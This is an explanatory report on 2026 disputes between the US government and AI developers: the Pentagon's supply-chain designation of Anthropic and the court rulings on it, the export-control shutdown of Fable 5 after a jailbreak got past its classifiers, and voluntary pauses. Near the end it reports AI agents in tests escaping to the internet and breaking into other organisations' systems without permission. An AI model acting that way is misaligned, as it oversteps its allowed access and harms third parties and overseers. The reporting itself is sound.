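In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described several ways Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. In the commercial version, automated safeguards look for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that forbids certain applications.

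The Pentagon uses a separate version of Claude, Claude Gov, whose usage policy is purely a contractual promise. Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, and it cannot change a model or switch it off once it is running on Pentagon systems. If officials broke the policy, Anthropic might learn of it only from a partner company or the press. It could then sue, or decline to supply the next model.

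A refusal trained into the model takes effect without anyone having to report a breach. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. The government's lawyers later cited the episode against the company, but Lin found no evidence that the agency had considered the refusals malicious or even negligent.

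Most customers who dislike a supplier's terms can only go to a competitor. The US government can also use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it, or exclude the company from government work as a security risk. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with both.

### The close relations of 2025

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, allowing it to support classified projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. In August, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

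Anthropic also set up a national security advisory council that August. Its members included former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat, as well as former senior officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the nuclear weapons programme. The council advised Anthropic and had no formal role in government, but its members knew how the Pentagon worked. Lin's account of the later negotiations doesn't mention the council, and there is no public sign that it softened the Pentagon's position.

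The company had also relaxed its rules for military work, which by January 2026 permitted offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. The rules had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and *lethal autonomous warfare*, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon granted the clearance and signed the $200 million agreement while both limits applied.

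### From negotiation to blacklist

In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

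On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy, which is harder to get than a clause in a single contract.

Another disagreement arose over a military operation. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. News reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

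Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or compromise government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

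Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, about 70 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon, from renting computing power to Anthropic.

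Civilian agencies began to comply the same day, although the dispute was about military contracts. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut Anthropic off within days.

On March 2, Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

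### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of the two posts, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon's classified network. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. These principles sound much like Anthropic's limits, but OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, and its restrictions relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. It also said it would keep control of its technical safeguards. A few days later, after criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

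In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". But he had an obvious interest in criticising a rival that had just taken the business, and technical safeguards could stop some misuse that a contract would only forbid. The two companies' terms differed most on conduct that is legal but dangerous. Anthropic wanted to rule out some surveillance that current law might allow, because it thought lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do. A restriction tied to existing law gives little protection against such surveillance.

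### Who should decide

The Pentagon's best argument is about democratic authority. The president and Congress decide how the military may use force and what surveillance is legal, and voters elect them and can remove them, but voters have no such control over Anthropic's executives. If every supplier added its own limits, officers would have to know which lawful acts each supplier's software allowed, possibly in the middle of an operation. Reasonable people also disagree about when surveillance becomes "mass" surveillance, and a supplier might interpret the limits more strictly than the government.

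Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin noted that this was an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that the company had asked for any other role in operational decisions. But a military commander would understandably dislike having to make that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objected for this reason to letting a vendor of critical AI reserve control over lawful military uses. Thayer works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration.

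Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions, but that a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Amodei told Michael that the company had based the limits on its knowledge of how these particular models behave and fail. The company believed that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons and that, if used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

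Anthropic's case is strongest on autonomous weapons, because a developer has tested its model and knows how often it makes mistakes. Its case on surveillance relies more on a political judgement that existing law protects Americans too little, which Congress has a better claim to make than a supplier. But a supplier that declines to take part doesn't stop Congress from deciding otherwise, or another company from selling.

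The two sides agreed on more than their public statements suggested. Anthropic never claimed that the Pentagon had to buy Claude on the company's terms, and Hegseth acknowledged that he had other vendors. The harder question was whether the government could not only take its business elsewhere but also punish Anthropic for refusing.

The contract was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the contract's value. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with concerns about the designation. A supplier that might have accepted the loss of one contract could find it much harder to keep its limits when it risks losing that much revenue.

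### Why there were two court cases

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases in different courts on March 9. It could challenge a designation under section 3252 of the military procurement code in an ordinary federal court, and it chose one in San Francisco. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive authority over challenges under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

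| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Judge Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Also under challenge | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Nothing else |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked all the measures | April 8: refused to pause the designation |
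| Main ruling | August 27: largely for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2 to 1 |

Lin's March injunction returned the parties to their position before February 27 but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In Washington, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they refused to pause the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. Anthropic had won against the other designation, but this one stayed in force for the time being. MeriTalk reported that it barred contractors from using Claude on defence contracts,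 but not from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

At the hearing in May, the two judges appointed by Trump focused on the nature of the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes one of them, Neomi Rao, calling the model "a fundamental black box". The other, Gregory Katsas, worried that it might not work as the government wanted.

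### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27 Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by acting without giving the company notice or a chance to respond. She rejected only a claim about the limits of presidential power and some claims against particular agencies.

The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the official in charge of intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The file contained no discussion of milder measures, which the law required Hegseth to consider.

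The memo also made an important factual error in warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then stopped relying on the memo's claim and argued instead that the company might secretly alter a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

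Only distrust of Anthropic itself remained. Lin thought section 3252 covered secret sabotage and did not apply to a company that openly insists on contract terms. She cited Michael's friendly March 4 email and later talks on government use of Anthropic's Mythos model as signs that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Her reasoning on free speech is weaker on one point. She concluded from a government filing that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that it would have, because he made acceptance the way to avoid it. But the two posts of February 27 attacked the company's rhetoric and supposed ideology at length, and the memo listed the company's statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The posts and memo are hard to read as an ordinary buyer's response to a failed negotiation.

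Lin set aside the designation under section 3252. She also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid military contractors from having any dealings with Anthropic, a part of his order that the government had stopped defending. A trade association quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* said the decision removed uncertainty for companies that wanted to work with the government.

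On September 3, Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He had a legal basis for saying so despite the court's ruling, because the designation under the 2018 act still applied and Lin had no power to remove it.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Three weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion, which Katsas wrote and Rao joined. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act does not require a bad motive, and thought the law depended on what the company did. They reasoned that it can be a covered risk if a supplier might shape a product to refuse some of the government's lawful uses.

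Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the one in Michael's memo. The Pentagon could keep a tested model for years, but the model would soon be out of date, and Anthropic's choices would shape its replacement too.

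But the same is true of every AI developer. OpenAI also decides how its models behave, and it said it would keep control of its safeguards. Anthropic differed because it had openly refused some uses. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had not meant the act to cover "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". The act lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering only deliberate deception and subversion. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

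The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The Pentagon had sent its supporting material on March 19, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on June 3. Since Anthropic had made its case and lost, the judges saw no harm in its not having had the chance earlier. A chance to respond after the decision is a weak safeguard for a supplier, because an official who has publicly called a decision final is unlikely to change his mind.

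The two courts could reach different conclusions about the designations without contradicting each other, because the laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But they disagreed about free speech. Lin thought the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, whereas Katsas and Rao thought the Pentagon had excluded Claude because the company refused an essential contract term. Katsas and Rao were reviewing only that exclusion, while Lin also had to judge a government-wide ban and a boycott. Retaliation is a more natural explanation for those wider measures than for a department's decision to remove one product from its own systems.

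CCIA, a trade association whose members include large technology firms, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision left contractors less certain about what could get them excluded. Frazier argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own statements supported a narrower reading of the law.

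On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On November 20, with the petition still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act remained in force.

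### What the contract protected

The contract terms prohibited the two uses of Claude for as long as the Pentagon was willing to buy under them. Nobody has shown publicly that officials broke the terms, but Anthropic had no way to check. The terms also left the Pentagon free to seek another company's model for those uses.

Lin's ruling restored Anthropic's right to compete for work at civilian agencies and freed military contractors to deal with the company on matters unrelated to the Pentagon. But one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had already switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. No court could make the Pentagon accept the two limits. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her orders let it end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. Even if the full D.C. Circuit overturns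 the remaining designation, the Pentagon will have no duty to buy Claude again.

Anthropic had unusual bargaining power because the Pentagon depended on it. Michael said in May that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" for AI, which helps explain why officials threatened to compel the company as well as exclude it. He promised that the department would never again rely on a single vendor. With several suppliers on its classified systems, the Pentagon would have less reason to punish a company for refusing to allow a particular use, but the refusal would also do less to prevent that use.

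## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was still in court when other parts of the government decided they needed the company because of Mythos, the model it announced in April 2026. Mythos could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades, then combine several of them into a working attack. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes Project Glasswing, a programme through which Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. After consulting US security agencies, Anthropic extended access to about 40 more software companies.

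The administration wanted wider access too. On April 17, nine days after the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, Amodei met White House officials to discuss Mythos. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Officials trying to protect banks cared little about the limits at issue in the Pentagon dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who feared attacks on the financial system, had helped restore contact with the company.

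The arrangement soon created new distrust. Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that would get Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked. But by early June the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls.

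### From release to shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had stronger safeguards, including *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests. A source at the company told Axios that the government had tested Fable before the release and explicitly approved it. Such approval had no legal weight under the June 2 executive order.

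Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

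Officials say they spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, but an Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was narrow and did not withdraw the models. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was acting at President Trump's direction. By about 10 p.m. nobody could use either model.

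Three letters from Lutnick determined who could use the models over the following weeks.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Licence required for access by any foreign national, anywhere | The same |
| June 26 | No licence required for listed organisations and their foreign staff, or for Anthropic's foreign staff | No change |
| June 30 | Requirement withdrawn | Requirement withdrawn |

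The June 26 list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". On July 1, Fable 5 became publicly available again, 19 days after the shutdown.

### How a single letter could do this

Export controls usually work through published rules about goods, destinations and buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also send an *is-informed letter* to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, effective immediately. The bureau has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds nothing new in the use of such a letter, but calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

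The letter cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It didn't mention hacking or Amazon's findings.

The order's ban on foreign users also applied to people in the US. Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The ban therefore covered, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, as well as many of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and the letter threatened criminal penalties, so the company shut out all its customers.

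Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If that was the goal, the government used a power over foreign military intelligence to withdraw a product from Americans as well.

Lawyers also doubted that using Fable was an export. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the bureau lacked this power.

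The government could reasonably reply that an answer helping somebody build a cyberweapon might count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop or use controlled items (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter restricted the models themselves and never specified which answers, or which controlled items, were the problem.

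Few people could review the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that "is informed" letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law on emerging technologies. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence he had relied on and what would persuade him to lift the order.

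Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or sue. The export-control statute exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review of agency action, so a challenger would probably have to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Even a successful suit by Anthropic might not have been faster than negotiating, since the controls lasted 18 days and Anthropic had needed 17 days to win its first injunction against the Pentagon.

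### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Lutnick's June 30 letter, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for releasing current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give government testers expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks, supply computing power for government research and help write a voluntary industry standard. The company had also trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

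Some of these promises were familiar from Anthropic's 2024 testing agreement, but Commerce could now respond to a breach by forcing the company's best models off the market. Commerce alone decides whether a breach has occurred. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the specific terms are undisclosed, and the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers no notice, hearing or appeal.

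### Security flaw, misunderstanding or political pressure

The security case for the order begins with Anthropic's own warning that Mythos was too dangerous for the public. The company then released the same kind of model to the public behind safeguards, and Amazon's researchers got past them within days. In one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. British government testers also reported substantial progress against the safeguards on launch day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had issued the order reluctantly after he refused.

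Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed nothing unusual. When it repeated Amazon's tests, older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but outside experts supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives eventually signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders of a system normally ask.

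The government has published no evidence that the flaw was worse than this. Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and a US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests. If those tests came before the letter, officials had only about a day after Jassy's call to do them. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence officials had. Anthropic said officials had never raised this suspicion with the company.

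Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, and this has some support because the two sides judged safeguards by different standards. Officials reportedly wanted protections that nobody could bypass. Anthropic thought no developer could currently provide them and aimed to make serious jailbreaks rare and difficult. Axios' *Anthropic's Fable 5 scramble* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said the two sides "just speak in different languages". But Lutnick wanted the models offline, so the misunderstanding can't have been about the letter's effect. By that evening Amodei had also explained his technical objections, and officials had rejected them.

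Others suspected political pressure. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic four months earlier, and Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Officials restricted no other model at the time, although other models could reproduce Amazon's results. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

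Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Officials also said that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. Their treatment of OpenAI two weeks later was consistent with this. Bessent and Lutnick, who were central to the decision, then helped to end the dispute, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to hurt the company.

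The most likely explanation is that officials seem to have been genuinely afraid of models like Mythos and also had little trust in Anthropic when it told them this jailbreak was minor. A company on better terms with them might have had a few days to show that it was.

### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI was on better terms with the administration. It had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Altman discussed the model with Lutnick on June 24, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government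 had tested and approved it.

About 20 companies received GPT-5.6 on June 26. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and it received no letter threatening penalties. Its early briefings prevented a sudden recall, but the release was still delayed.

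Kessler later told Congress that other developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order. This gives them a reason to cooperate, as the threat of regulation would, except that they fear a private letter instead of a law that applies to everyone. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through such letters.

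Private letters may also make the government's advisers less candid. Officials knew how dangerous Mythos could be partly because Anthropic had told them, and they learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Security researchers might also hesitate to report a small flaw if doing so could cause a worldwide shutdown.

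### A lawful power to block releases

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In an essay days earlier, Amodei had similarly proposed that the government be able to stop a model that presented unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against political favouritism.

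This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic opposed letting California punish inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. The company had a good reason to change its mind, because waiting for harm is harder to defend when a model can attack software better than nearly any human. Critics can still point out that when the government asked Anthropic to withdraw a model, it refused because it considered the flaw minor. In Anthropic's defence, the proposal would have given that judgement to an independent assessor, and no such assessor existed in June.

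A statute could have required Commerce to show Anthropic written evidence, apply a published standard and tell the company what it had to fix. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. The main difficulty is speed, because officials could not wait weeks for a hearing if a jailbreak really gave criminals the full abilities of Mythos. The temporary power that the Center for American Progress has proposed would be one solution, since it would let officials act within hours but soon require them to defend the decision before a judge.

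The process would also need a scale for measuring how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily it can be turned into a real attack and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. The scale could have helped in June, but the companies writing it would also benefit from low scores, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture long before this. It would be better for an independent body such as CAISI to write the scale, with technical advice from the companies.

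Kessler told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". From the administration's point of view, the existing method had worked quickly. It forced the models offline in a day and obtained new safeguards and promises in less than three weeks, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling.

### Whether Anthropic's standing shortened the ban

Anthropic had plenty of access to senior officials during the ban. Amodei spent the first weekend calling them. Talks in Washington reached an impasse on June 16, and the next day he attended a G7 lunch in France with Trump, Bessent and Lutnick, but the controls stayed in place.

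Progress came through technical work, in which Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. A US official said that CAISI and the National Security Agency judged the company's initial changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgement covered the old safeguards too, it gave little support to the original order.

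Personal relations may also have helped. Fortune (2026) cited people familiar with the talks who said that Amodei had reduced friction by taking a hands-off role, although another source told Axios that he had never stepped aside. Lutnick addressed his final letter to Brown. But the government had its own reasons to settle. A long ban could have damaged confidence in American AI, and the ban was keeping a useful tool from people who defend computer systems.

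The comparison with OpenAI suggests that good standing had a limited effect on how long a restriction lasted. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and 19 days for the return of Fable 5. Standing may have had more effect on the method, since OpenAI received a request and Anthropic received an order, but Anthropic had already refused a request.

On September 1 a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he answered. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*, reports that Lutnick introduced Brown to a meeting of G20 ministers the next day, where Brown praised a post by Trump in favour of data centres. Lutnick attributed his trust to Anthropic's compliance and did not mention the quality of its advice. The Pentagon, however, still considered the company a supply-chain risk.

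## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

A developer that thinks its models are becoming too dangerous can slow down without waiting for a government to act. Anthropic promised in 2023 to do this under certain conditions, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its most important work in late summer 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to itself

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, borrows from biosafety levels, the graded precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic named capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon, and matched them to sets of safeguards. If a model reached one of these capabilities before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training or hold back the release.

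No outsider could enforce the policy. Anthropic decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Even so, the policy imposed a burden on the company. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model with tighter security and with classifiers that block dangerous requests. Its researchers had reported earlier that year that a version of these classifiers increased the computing needed to run a model by 23.7 percent.

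Rivals copied the general idea. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But in April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. It now promises to delay a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead. The revised policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds a commitment to publish regular reports on the risks of its models.

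The company gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not passed the rules it had hoped would replace voluntary policies. A company acting alone probably couldn't put the strongest safeguards in place, particularly those against theft by foreign intelligence services. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors went ahead.

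Kaplan's argument is hard to dismiss, because a careful developer that stops may lose the lead to a less careful one. But every developer can reason this way, and if they all do, none stops. The new promise also lapses in a close race, when the old one would have mattered most.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On September 28 it also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Altman told CNBC the next day that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model."

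OpenAI has not said what the pauses cost. A hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year on computing for training would leave about $300 million worth of computing idle during an eleven-day pause, unless it could switch the machines to other work. It would also lose eleven days of training while its rivals continued. No rival is known to have paused alongside OpenAI.

The September pause led to changes. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures address the fault that caused the pause. OpenAI chose when to stop, what to fix and when to restart, so the episode shows that a company can manage a short pause for a specific repair. Deciding to pause for several months while rivals continued would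 be much harder.

### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. California later sued OpenAI over the breach.

Other developers soon reported incidents too. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported a similar incident, and New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) also lists Google among the companies with incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from mid-September, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development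 would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Some of the companies agreed with that majority. Several developers called in September for a slower pace at the frontier, and Duball describes Amodei as the loudest of them in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But the developers had not settled what the government should do. Amodei told reporters at the end of the month that AI had "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was "still under discussion". Anthropic had made its most definite request in June, when it supported a lawful power to block unsafe releases.

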